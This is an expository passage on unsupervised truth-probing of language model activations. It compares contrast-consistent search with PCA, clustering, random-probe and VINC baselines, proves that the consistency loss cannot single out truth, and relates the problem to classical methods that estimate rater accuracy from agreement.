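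Rescaling matters less than subtracting the averages. Burns and colleagues divided each set of activations by a single number based on its average length, and report that this step was not essential. Dividing everything by one number leaves the relative variance of different directions unchanged, and a linear probe can compensate by adjusting its weights. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which normalizes separately within clusters of similar activations, describes the standard step as division by the standard deviation. Doing this separately for each number in the activation shrinks the directions that vary most and enlarges those that vary least, so it can change which property the PCA method finds.

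### Affirmed and negated statements

Researchers can also form contrast pairs by adding "not" to a statement. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along a different one when they contain a negation. It describes both using a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive direction. True statements lie on the same side along the general truth direction whether or not they contain "not", but the true and false sides are reversed for negated statements along the polarity-sensitive direction.

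The polarity-sensitive direction in effect tracks whether the claim without "not" is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side of it, although only one is true. Training a probe only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions, because both give the same answers on those statements. If the probe learns the polarity-sensitive one, it will label true negated statements false and false ones true.

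One solution is to fit truth and polarity separately. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how this works in TTPD, a supervised probe introduced in *Truth is Universal*. TTPD fits one direction to truth labels and another to polarity labels, which mark each statement as affirmative or negated. It then measures how far an activation lies along each direction and feeds the two numbers to a final classifier. Polarity labels are easy to get by checking for a negation, but TTPD also needs truth labels.

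Schouten and Bloem separated the directions without training on truth labels. For each city, they wrote four statements, affirming or denying that the city is in the right country or a wrong one, and compared all six pairs. Their method found three perpendicular directions in Llama 2. One separated true from false statements, another tracked whether the claim would be true without "not", and the last tracked whether "not" was present. The researchers still needed to know which statements were true to tell which direction was which.

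Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used negation to check an ordinary CCS probe. They paired harmful statements with safe ones, often by adding or removing "not", and attached both "Yes" and "No" to each. Their contradiction index is the product of the probe's two "Yes" outputs plus the product of its two "No" outputs. If the probe gives 0.92 to "Yes" after the safe statement and 0.14 after the harmful one, with "No" outputs of 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.20. If the "Yes" outputs are 0.85 and 0.88 and the "No" outputs are 0.15 and 0.12, the index rises to 0.77 because the probe gives "Yes" a high score for both statements, even though they contradict each other.

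A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least two billion parameters, this changed the average index by 0.32, while switching between negated and rephrased pairs changed it by 0.07. The word "not" appeared in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so detecting the word alone would hardly have helped to tell them apart. The probes seem to respond to how "not" changes a statement's meaning. But the analysis kept only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, and harmfulness is different from falsehood.

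The choice of layer affects which direction a probe is likely to find. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that at layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation in activations, while the general direction explained about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive one. An unsupervised probe that favours high-variance directions is therefore more likely to misjudge negated statements when trained on an early layer.

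## Simpler ways to find the direction: PCA, clustering and random probes

Once the texts are paired and their activations normalized, CCS is one of several ways to choose a direction. The other methods work directly on the paired differences, d = φ⁺ − φ⁻, with one vector for each question, and don't use probabilities. If they do as well as CCS, its accuracy comes more from the pairing than from its loss function.

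### The rivals as algorithms

The PCA (principal component analysis) method scores each question by w·d, where w is the unit vector in the direction of largest variance. A score above zero counts as "yes". The calculation has no random starting point, so it gives the same direction every time.

Burns and colleagues saw a weakness in relying on variance. A network could double its activations along one direction and halve the weights that read them in the next layer, and its output would be unchanged. Their second rival therefore looks for a direction along which the scores form two tight groups on either side of zero, whatever the scale. It minimizes this ratio:

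(variance of the negative scores + variance of the positive scores) / variance of all scores

Suppose four questions score −2.1, −1.9, 1.9 and 2.1 along one direction, and −3, −1, 1 and 3 along another. The PCA method picks the second direction because its variance is higher, at 5 against 4.01. The two-peaked search picks the first because its ratio is lower, at 0.005 against 0.4. The search runs gradient descent from 20 random directions and keeps the resulting direction with the lowest ratio.

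K-means with two clusters starts from two centres, assigns each difference to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The boundary lies halfway between the centres and need not be at zero, which can help when one answer is much more common than the other. In the earlier toy example, where 90% of the answers were "yes", a cut-off at zero gave 69% accuracy. K-means along the same direction would put the cut-off near −1.3 and give about 96% accuracy.

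The random probe is an untrained CCS probe with random initial weights. It serves as a minimum baseline, and researchers usually score it as they do CCS, using whichever of the two labellings gives higher accuracy.

### The 2022 comparison

Burns and colleagues ran the first two rivals on the same ten datasets and six models as CCS.

| Model | CCS (%) | PCA method (%) | Two-peaked search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
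| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| Mean of these five | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |

Both alternatives reach more than 98% of CCS's accuracy. Guessing already gives 50%, which inflates that ratio, but they also keep about 95% of CCS's margin over guessing. Emmons (2023), whose analysis Farquhar and colleagues cite, concluded that the contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance, and that the consistency loss may matter little.

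The averages support him, although CCS beats the PCA method by more than three points on T5 and UnifiedQA and by 12 points on T0. CCS also learns a constant b, which the PCA method lacks, but b can't explain these leads because it cancels out of the answer.

### What consistency contributes

Schouten and Bloem tested the two parts of the CCS loss separately, on five datasets where CCS works well with Llama 2. Without the consistency term, accuracy stayed at 94% on Amazon reviews and fell from 87% to 81% on IMDB film reviews. Without the confidence term, accuracy fell to 67% on Amazon and 60% on IMDB.

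On its own, the consistency term favours directions along which the activations hardly vary, since every output is then near 0.5. The confidence term can work alone because normalization makes the scores of each half average zero and these probes had no constant b, so a probe could not reach a low loss by rating every text as false.

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reports that trained probes often break the consistency rule on new questions. Their loss on test questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. The probes often rated both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, yet chose the right answer. Burns replied that he cares mainly about grouping the texts accurately, and that a researcher can include the questions of interest in the unlabelled training data.

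All this counts against the consistency loss in CCS, but not against consistency as such, because the PCA method rewards it too. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the two halves along a direction, the variance of their difference is:

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = Var(s⁺) + Var(s⁻) − 2Cov(s⁺, s⁻)

The first two terms are large when scores lie far from zero, much as the confidence loss is low when outputs are extreme. The covariance is negative when one half tends to score high where the other scores low, so the last term is larger when the two answers are opposite. With PCA, confidence and consistency can make up for each other. For example, scores of 2 and −2 differ by as much as scores of 4 and 0, though only the first pair is consistent.

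One of Schouten and Bloem's methods keeps only the covariance. It subtracts the variance of the activations, which cancels the first two terms, and finds the direction where the halves vary most strongly in opposite ways. At the full stop after the answer word, where the PCA method had dropped almost to chance, accuracy rose from 51% to 99% on the cities dataset and from 53% to 93% on Amazon reviews. So opposition between the halves is very informative when a method measures it well. The particular formula in CCS seems dispensable. Fry and colleagues likewise found that a different loss, built from the midpoint of each pair and the displacement between its halves, can produce a probe with nearly the same weights.

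### VINC and paraphrases

Belrose, Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI built on the same decomposition. Their method, VINC, stands for variance, invariance and negative covariance. It needs each statement in several wordings, and looks for the direction that maximizes:

variance of the scores − α × covariance between the two halves − β × variance across paraphrases

α and β set the weight of each penalty. The covariance term penalizes a direction that gives a statement and its negation similar scores. The paraphrase term penalizes a direction that gives paraphrases different scores, such as 3 for "Paris is the capital of France" and 1 for "France's capital is Paris". EleutherAI reasons that a logically consistent person would believe both sentences to about the same degree. It compares paraphrasing a sentence to altering a photograph to train an image classifier, since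 the altered copy looks different but shows the same object.

Every term is a quadratic function of the direction, so the best direction is the leading eigenvector of a single matrix. Computing it directly is faster than training CCS and requires no random restarts. The later version, VINC-S, can also use any available labels.

Schouten and Bloem's covariance method has a similar closed form but no paraphrase term, and its results give an idea of how much accuracy such a solution loses. It almost exactly matched CCS on the datasets where CCS gave stable results. On the others, it fell between the best and worst of 30 CCS runs, so its main advantage over CCS was reliability.

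The paraphrase term should remove directions that depend on wording, such as a preference for longer answers, but it can't remove those that depend on meaning. In the COPA example, the strongest contrast separated pleasant from unpleasant events, and rewording "I smiled at him" would leave the event just as pleasant.

### How well random probes score

Roger compared CCS with random, untrained probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of these datasets, random probes averaged 75%. Choosing the more accurate of the two possible labellings explains little of the gain over 50%, since with 400 test questions it would raise the accuracy of guessing only to about 52%. Roger argues that later work should compare CCS with random probes rather than with 50%.

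The toy model of paired differences suggests one way to interpret an accuracy of 75%. Suppose the questions are balanced, truth contributes half of the total variance, and the other half is random noise spread thinly over many directions. Along a random direction, the noise is then larger than the contribution of truth on half of the questions, on average. It points the wrong way on half of those, so the probe gets a quarter of the questions wrong. In such data, the truth direction would have by far the most variance, and any of the rival methods would find it.

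Real activations are messier, but the calculation shows how random probes and PCA can both score highly for the same reason. Burns took Roger's result as slight extra evidence that truth is salient. He also pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts errors to a fifth, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets.

### Twenty orthogonal probes

Roger then asked whether CCS finds the only good direction. He trained a probe, then a second one whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, and continued this way for 20 rounds. He credits the idea to Belrose. With all datasets combined, the first probe on UnifiedQA was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the 20 rounds.

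He concluded that there are at least 20 candidates for the direction that represents a model's beliefs. Since combinations of these probes often work too, he estimated that finding the right direction would take at least 20 bits of information, whereas Burns had hoped that a few bits would be enough.

But probes at right angles can use the same information. Suppose that every true text has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). A probe that uses only the first number is always right, and so is one that uses only the second, although their directions are perpendicular. Burns similarly replied that if true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different boundaries will separate them. He cares whether the probes classify the questions differently. The first two probes can't differ much, because their accuracies of 92%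 and 91% mean that they must agree on at least 83% of the questions.

Roger also removed the single direction from the average false activation to the average true one, which takes labels to compute. Both CCS and supervised probes then fell to about 50% accuracy. In the example above, removing the direction (1, 1, 1) likewise turns every activation into (0, 0, 0). Burns interpreted Roger's result as a sign that there is functionally just one truth-like feature.

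That is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Suppose a network contained two separate features, each a noisy indicator of truth with its own errors. The average difference would include both, and removing it would leave only the difference between their errors, which does not indicate truth. Linear probes would fail here too. A commenter on Roger's post made the same objection using simulated data.

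The experiments therefore rule out a unique probe direction, but they don't show how many distinct features the probes reflect. Finding out would require questions for which the candidate features predict different answers, and ordinary test sets contain few such questions.

Deleting the CCS direction is a poor way to test whether a network uses its representation of truth, because it leaves almost all of the information in place. Burns suggested instead using the answers from CCS to form two groups and deleting the difference between their averages, which would need no labels.

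### Easy to find, or merely the largest?

Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and the PCA method question by question, on three datasets and three models, including Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Two methods with accuracies a and b and independent errors should agree by chance on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 82% when both are 90% accurate. CCS and the PCA method agreed more often than this in every case. On Chinchilla, the PCA method and k-means also did at least as well as CCS across the layers tested.

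One argument is that CCS can't be exploiting a special structure of knowledge if a method that ignores this structure gives similar answers. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the PCA method also uses the structure through its covariance term, which rewards opposite scores for the two halves of a contrast pair. It is also weak evidence that the two methods agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. Both read the same activations, so an ambiguous film review is likely to mislead both, just as it might mislead two people reading it separately.

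Burns and colleagues attribute the success of so many methods to the salience of truth. This is probably right on easy tasks such as Amazon reviews, but the methods would also agree if they all found the largest contrast in the pairs, which on those tasks is between correct and incorrect answers. We can tell the two explanations apart only on tasks where some other contrast is larger.

Schouten and Bloem's results include two such datasets, with activations taken at the answer word. On COPA, the PCA method scored 54%, about as badly as CCS. On RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, median CCS accuracy was 50% and the PCA method scored 49%. Yet both methods usually missed the direction with the second-largest variance, which was 71% accurate on COPA and 68% on RTE. But "largest" can't simply mean the most variance, because CCS still worked when activations were taken at the full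 stop, where the PCA method failed.

Agreement between these methods is therefore weak evidence that they have found truth. It mostly shows that the pairs contain one dominant contrast. On COPA and RTE, the second component was better, but discovering this required labels.

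## Why the consistency loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by claiming that few features in a language model, apart from truth, are likely to satisfy the method's consistency properties. Farquhar and colleagues proved two theorems that together show that a probe that tracks a completely irrelevant property of the questions can have the same loss as one that tracks truth.

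### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

The zero-loss theorem applies to any function h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. The function could mark whether the correct answer is "yes", whether the question has an even number of letters, or how a coin landed. Define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

This probe has a CCS loss of zero, which is the lowest possible, and its answer to every question is h(q). The proof only requires putting the two outputs into the formulas:

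consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

average estimate of "yes" = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h

The table illustrates this with four questions. One probe follows the correct answers, and the other follows whether the question starts with "Are".

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | "Are" probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
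|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are whales fish? | no | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe gives one text 1 and the other 0, so both probes have zero loss. The "Are" probe gets two of the four answers right, no better than guessing. There are 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions, and each corresponds to a probe with zero loss.

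A real CCS probe can't output exactly 0 or 1, because the sigmoid only approaches these values, but this makes little difference. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of 0.0001, and larger weights bring the loss closer to zero.

### Turning one probe into another at equal loss

The two outputs of a trained probe, p⁺ and p⁻, rarely add up to exactly one, but the equal-loss theorem covers such probes. For any probe and any target function g, relevant or not, we can replace p⁺ and p⁻ with their complements, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, wherever the probe's answer differs from g. The new probe answers every question q with g(q) and has the same loss as the old one.

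The theorem is false for the original loss, which can differ between a probe and its complement. In the earlier sign-ambiguity example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.05, while their complements, 0.1 and 0.8, have a loss of 0.02. This happens because the original confidence term lowers the loss for outputs near 0 but not for outputs near 1. If a probe had to give every text the same output, the original loss would be lowest at 0.4 and higher at its complement, 0.6.

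Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias, so they use a symmetric version:

symmetric confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)]²

For 0.9 and 0.2, the smallest of the four numbers is now 0.1. It is also 0.1 for the complements, 0.1 and 0.8, so the total loss is 0.02 in both cases. A probe that always outputs 0.4 has the same loss as one that always outputs 0.6.

With this correction, the proof is short. Taking complements changes the consistency loss to [(1 − p⁺) − p⁻]². This equals the original loss because the quantity in brackets is p⁺ − (1 − p⁻) with its sign reversed. In the confidence loss, p⁺ trades places with 1 − p⁺, and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻, so the minimum is still over the same four numbers. The average estimate of "yes" changes from m to 1 − m, which reverses the answer unless m is exactly 0.5. The published proof omits this exception, in which CCS answers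 "no" both before and after the change, but such ties hardly ever occur in practice.

The bias in the original loss doesn't help single out truth either. Replacing each output p with 1 − p lowers the original loss when a pair's outputs add up to more than one and raises it when they add up to less. Whether the sum is above or below one has nothing to do with which answer is correct. The zero-loss theorem also holds for the original loss without correction.

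### What a linear probe can fit

Both theorems are about functions that assign probabilities to texts. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such function, or that training would find it.

On a small training set, a linear probe can fit almost any set of yes-or-no answers. The probe has one weight for each number in the activation. If there are at least as many weights as activations, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, the weights can give every activation any score we like. Normalization makes the scores for each half of the contrast pairs average zero, so the probe can't answer "yes" to everything. It can still fit any set of answers with at least one "yes" and one "no", and scaling up the weights then brings the loss as close to zero as we like.

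Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets. With one prompt template, that makes 1,200 activations. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, each activation has 5,120 numbers, so a linear probe could fit nearly any of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. But Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine templates at once, which makes roughly 10,800 activations. Because that is more than 5,120, the probe is no longer guaranteed to fit nearly any set of answers, although it might still fit many irrelevant ones.

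Checking the loss on new questions, which requires no labels, can expose a probe that memorized its training answers, but not one that learned a systematic feature other than truth. Suppose a probe has fitted the results of 600 coin tosses. On a new question, nothing makes its outputs for the two texts opposite. If the outputs stay close to 0 or 1, they will nearly match about half the time, and each such pair adds about 1 or more to the loss. The average loss on new questions would then be about 0.5 or more. But a probe that had learned to follow the word "Are" would keep a low loss, because the pattern continues in the new questions.

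Supervised probes have the same excess freedom. In the discussion below the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, its author describes probes with 5,120 weights fitted to 80% of 3,000 statements about cities. Some were less than 50% accurate on the remaining 20%. A likely explanation is that they had learned chance patterns in the training set. Suppose 20 statements mention India and half of them are true. If 9 of the 16 in the training set are true, only 1 of the other 4 is. A probe that learned to associate India with truth would get three of those four wrong.

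### What the network has to represent

For the "Are" probe to work on new questions, the activations must encode more than the first word. Both texts in a pair start with the same word, so a probe that only detects "Are" gives them the same output and has a high consistency loss. The probe has to output 1 for "Are … Yes" and "Is … No", and 0 for the other two combinations. This is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first word and the answer word. If a network encodes these two properties only along separate directions, a linear probe can't compute their XOR and can get at most three of the four combinations right.

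The experiments in that post suggested that language models often encode XORs in a form that a linear probe can read, even when the combination has no obvious use. One commenter tried to replicate this on another model with the XOR of a product review's sentiment and a name placed before the review. Probes were at least 90% accurate on each property separately but at most 75% on the XOR. A probe that gets only three of the four equally common combinations right also scores 75%, so the result is little evidence that the model encoded the XOR.

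Commenters proposed two explanations for the original finding. A network might compute many combinations in case they are useful later, or the XORs might be a by-product of interference, if the network represents one property slightly differently when the other is present. Either way, one commenter expects such incidental combinations to be less salient than the features the network mainly relies on.

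Truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR, of the correct answer and the attached answer. "Are whales fish? No" is true because the two match. A network is likely to represent this XOR more strongly than irrelevant ones, because whether a statement is true helps to predict the text that follows. So even if a linear probe can read many irrelevant XORs, training may still pick out the truth direction, because the loss is easier to reduce along directions where the activations vary a lot. That would be due to the network's representations, not the consistency rule.

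### Why more logic does not help

Requiring a probe to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "if … then", as well as negation, would still not single out the true answers. If n questions are logically independent, meaning that no combination of answers to some of them settles another, then all 2ⁿ sets of answers are coherent, which is 1,048,576 sets for 20 questions.

Any answers to the basic questions can be extended to compound statements without breaking a rule of logic. We mark "A and B" true if both parts are marked true, "A or B" true if at least one is, and so on. For example, the "Are" labelling marks "Cats are mammals" and "Whales are fish" as true, so to stay consistent it only has to mark "Cats are mammals and whales are fish" as true too.

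The conjunction test that Burns and colleagues proposed for the sign ambiguity excludes a probe that reverses the truth value of every statement, including compound ones. A probe can still pass if it reverses only the basic statements and computes the truth values of compounds from those reversed values.

Logical connections between questions rule out some sets of answers, but usually not many. For example, if the answers to "Is Paris in France?" and "Is all of France in Europe?" are both "yes", the answer to "Is Paris in Europe?" must also be "yes". This rules out one of the eight possible sets of answers and leaves seven, including the set in which every answer is "no". Adding more facts about geography would help only if we already knew they were true, in which case they would be labels.

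Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) make the argument with probabilities in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. For any statement x and any property P, such as being commonly believed, the probability that x is true and has P plus the probability that x is false or lacks P equals one. They conclude that even a check against all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

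CCS can penalize their example property, "true and commonly believed", at least on questions where common belief is mistaken. This is because CCS applies the same probe to both texts in a pair. Suppose most people wrongly believe that lightning never strikes the same place twice. The statement that it can is true but not commonly believed, and its negation is commonly believed but false. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should therefore give both texts 0, which has a consistency loss of 1. To reach zero consistency loss, the probe would have to apply a different criterion to each text.

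Their other example, "believed by most people", doesn't have this weakness, because the majority's beliefs obey the rule about negation just as an astrologer's do. More logical rules would not exclude it either, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.

Levinstein and Herrmann raise a related problem for supervised probes, which may learn "accepted by the scientific community" or "easily verified online" if these coincide with truth in the training data. Labels at least exclude every property that differs from truth on a training question, whereas coherence doesn't exclude such properties.

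### Low loss without truth in LLaMA 30b

Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b. They paired simple statements about science and companies with their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They normalized the statements and their negations separately, then trained nonlinear probes with one hidden layer of 100 units on three of the model's last layers.

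| Layer (of 60) | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are close to zero, yet accuracy is close to 50%, the minimum under the usual scoring rule. About half the affirmative statements and half the negated ones were true, so an accurate probe would average near 0.5 on both groups. The probes in layers 56 and 60 rated nearly every affirmative statement as true and nearly every negated one as false, which means they had learned to detect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify how the probes in layer 52 reached a low loss, but it was in some other way.

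Normalization is supposed to prevent this, but a nonlinear probe can use differences between the groups other than their averages, such as the spread of their activations. Linear probes did no better, however. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, Levinstein and Herrmann report losses of 0.002 to 0.004 and accuracies of 53% to 56% for linear probes.

After normalization, affirmative and negated statements have the same average score, so a linear probe can't rate every affirmative statement as true and every negated one as false. It might still detect negation in most pairs, or it might have fitted an accidental set of answers. The second is possible because the pairs built from the 550 negated company statements supplied at most 1,100 activations, while a linear probe on a model of this size has several thousand weights. The paper gives one loss per layer and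 doesn't separate training pairs from new ones, so its figures don't show which explanation is correct.

It is also unclear how much information about truth a probe could have found in the last layers, because even supervised probes barely learned to judge negated statements there. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on affirmative statements about other topics, the probes were 81% to 83% accurate on the science statements but only 37% to 41% accurate on their negations. We would expect scores below 50% from a probe that had learned the polarity-sensitive direction. Adding the affirmative science statements and the negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53% to 60%.

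The choice of layers may have contributed. A commenter on the shorter version recommends middle layers, and another reports that the best probe on Llama 3.3 70B used layer 22 of 80. The experiments still clearly show that a probe can reach a low CCS loss without tracking truth, but they are weaker evidence that CCS overlooked a usable truth feature in LLaMA 30b.

### A bet about what models represent

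A defender of CCS can accept both theorems, because Burns and colleagues claimed that few features in a language model are likely to be consistent, not that few functions are. Assigning answers to questions by coin toss defines a function, but nothing would lead a network to represent it. On this view, CCS has always relied on an assumption about which features models represent, and only experiments can settle whether it holds.

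Supervised learning also relies on training to find a good solution among many. Countless functions fit a set of labelled examples but disagree about new ones, yet classifiers often generalize well. The existence of bad solutions therefore doesn't show that training will find them. But CCS relies more heavily on training to find a good solution, because it has no labels to determine the answers even to the training questions.

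Levinstein and Herrmann accept part of this reply. They reject the argument that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next token. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Tracking truth could likewise help a model predict text, and they consider whether models do so largely an empirical question. If models do track truth, a truth feature exists, but it may not be the most salient feature, and many others may also be consistent.

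There is little reason to think that a lack of space keeps the number of rivals small. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish between features that activations represent linearly and features that a linear method can also read out. They note that, by older results, activations can represent m features linearly in on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions if at most k features are active at once and the method of reading them may be nonlinear. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. This is a limit on capacity, not an estimate of how many rivals CCS faces, because linear probes may be unable to read many of these features and many may not be consistent under negation.

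CCS sometimes finds a feature in a model's activations that clearly tracks something close to the correct answer. Arbitrary answers would be right about half the time, and CCS did far better than that on easy tasks such as Amazon reviews. But it failed in the negation experiments on LLaMA 30b, and Farquhar and colleagues produced other failures by adding irrelevant features to the text.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the outcome to inductive biases, the tendencies that make training settle on one solution when many fit equally well. These biases can depend on the prompt, the optimization algorithm and the model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of them will favour knowledge. Success on film reviews therefore doesn't guarantee success on a new set of questions, even if the loss on those questions is low. Agreement can identify a target without labels under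 additional assumptions, for example about how different sources of evidence make errors, but the CCS loss includes no such assumption.

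## When agreement without labels does identify the right answer

Since the 1970s, statisticians have used agreement between unreliable sources to estimate how often each one is wrong, even when nobody knows the right answers. Their methods are worth comparing with CCS because each depends on an explicit assumption about the sources or the data.

### Raters of unknown reliability

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their procedure alternates between two steps. According to documentation from the data-labelling company Toloka, one step uses the current error rates to compute the probability that each possible answer is true, and the other uses those probabilities to update the error rates.

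Suppose raters A, B and C are wrong on 10%, 20% and 30% of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. On one question they answer "yes", "yes" and "no". If the true answer is "yes", the probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216. If it is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.014. The probability that the true answer is "yes" is therefore about 94%. If only A answers "yes", that probability is about 49%, so A's answer counts for almost as much as B's and C's combined.

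Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given the true answer. If B and C had copied from each other, their two answers would provide little more evidence than one.

### Solving for the errors

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that agreement rates alone can be enough. Two classifiers agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, they agree on a share a of the questions:

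a = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

This rearranges to

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Let A, B and C now be classifiers with the same error rates as the raters. A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. A researcher who sees only these three rates can compute 2a − 1 for each pair, which gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two numbers that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only A's error rate:

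(1 − 2e_A)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So 1 − 2e_A is 0.8, and A's error rate is 0.1. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, so their error rates are 0.2 and 0.3, and the researcher has found all three rates without labels.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the error rates 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Reversing every answer leaves the agreement rates unchanged, much as reversing a CCS probe leaves its grouping of the questions unchanged. Platanios and colleagues exclude this solution by assuming that every classifier does better than chance.

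Two classifiers would not be enough to determine the error rates, because an agreement rate of 74% fits error rates of 10% and 20%, but also 0% and 26%. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, likewise find that two independent sources of evidence don't determine the errors exactly, while three can.

Platanios and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers from NELL, a system that learns facts from web pages. The classifiers decide whether a phrase such as "Monongahela" names a river, and each uses different evidence, such as nearby adjectives, verbs or phrases. The estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range of 0 to 0.5. NELL's developers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but pairs of classifiers were wrong together roughly nine times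 as often as independence would imply.

Without independence, the equations have infinitely many solutions, because the rate at which each group of classifiers errs together becomes another unknown. Platanios and colleagues therefore chose the solution with the least dependence between errors. This reduced the average deviation on NELL to 0.5 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. In a harder test, classifiers used brain scans to work out which of two passages of a novel a person was reading. The estimates in that test were off by 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight.

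These are good results, but the preference for low dependence is itself an assumption. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that two classifiers' individual error rates don't determine the correlation between their errors.

### When the classifiers share a mistake

Suppose classifiers A, B and C all track majority opinion instead of truth. They depart from majority opinion independently, on 10%, 20% and 30% of the questions. The majority is right on 80% of the questions, and each classifier departs from it at the same rate whether the majority is right or wrong.

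The agreement rates are still 74%, 66% and 62%, so the calculation returns the same estimates. But A's true error rate is now 26%, because it disagrees with a correct majority on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the questions and agrees with a wrong one on 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%.

| Classifier | Error estimated from agreement | Error against majority opinion | Error against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
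| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The formula has correctly estimated the classifiers' errors, but against the wrong target. Voting doesn't help much. The researcher would expect a vote among A, B and C to be about 90% accurate, but it would be right only 74% of the time. With more classifiers of this kind, the expected accuracy would approach 100%, while the real accuracy would approach 80%.

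Choosing the solution with the least dependence would not help either, because the wrong estimates involve no dependence. Collecting more data would also fail, because the classifiers' answers depend only on majority opinion. Even a complete record of each classifier's answers would look the same as in the original example.

If we add a classifier D that is always right, it agrees with the majority on 80% of the questions. The calculation therefore assigns it an error rate of 0.2 and ranks it below A, which is less accurate but agrees with the majority more often.

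Another truth-tracking classifier, E, could at least expose the problem. Suppose E is wrong on 20% of the questions, independently of everything else. D and E then agree on 80% of the questions, but the error rates estimated from their agreement with A, B and C predict that they agree on only 61%. The mismatch shows that the five classifiers don't all track the same thing, but it doesn't show which group tracks the truth.

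Logical constraints provide another check. A later paper with the same main title, *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), combines agreement with logical rules, such as a rule that something can belong to at most one of several categories. If one classifier labels a phrase as a fish and another labels it as a city, at least one of them is wrong. Such rules can't detect a mistake that all the classifiers share if it is consistent with their other answers.

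Steinhardt and Liang relax the independence assumption differently. Their method estimates a model's error on new, unlabelled data when each input splits into three parts, called views, that are independent given the label. They note that handwritten digits can violate this assumption, because people write a 4 in several styles and the style affects the whole image. They therefore assume that the views are independent given a finer category, such as one style of 4, that still determines the digit.

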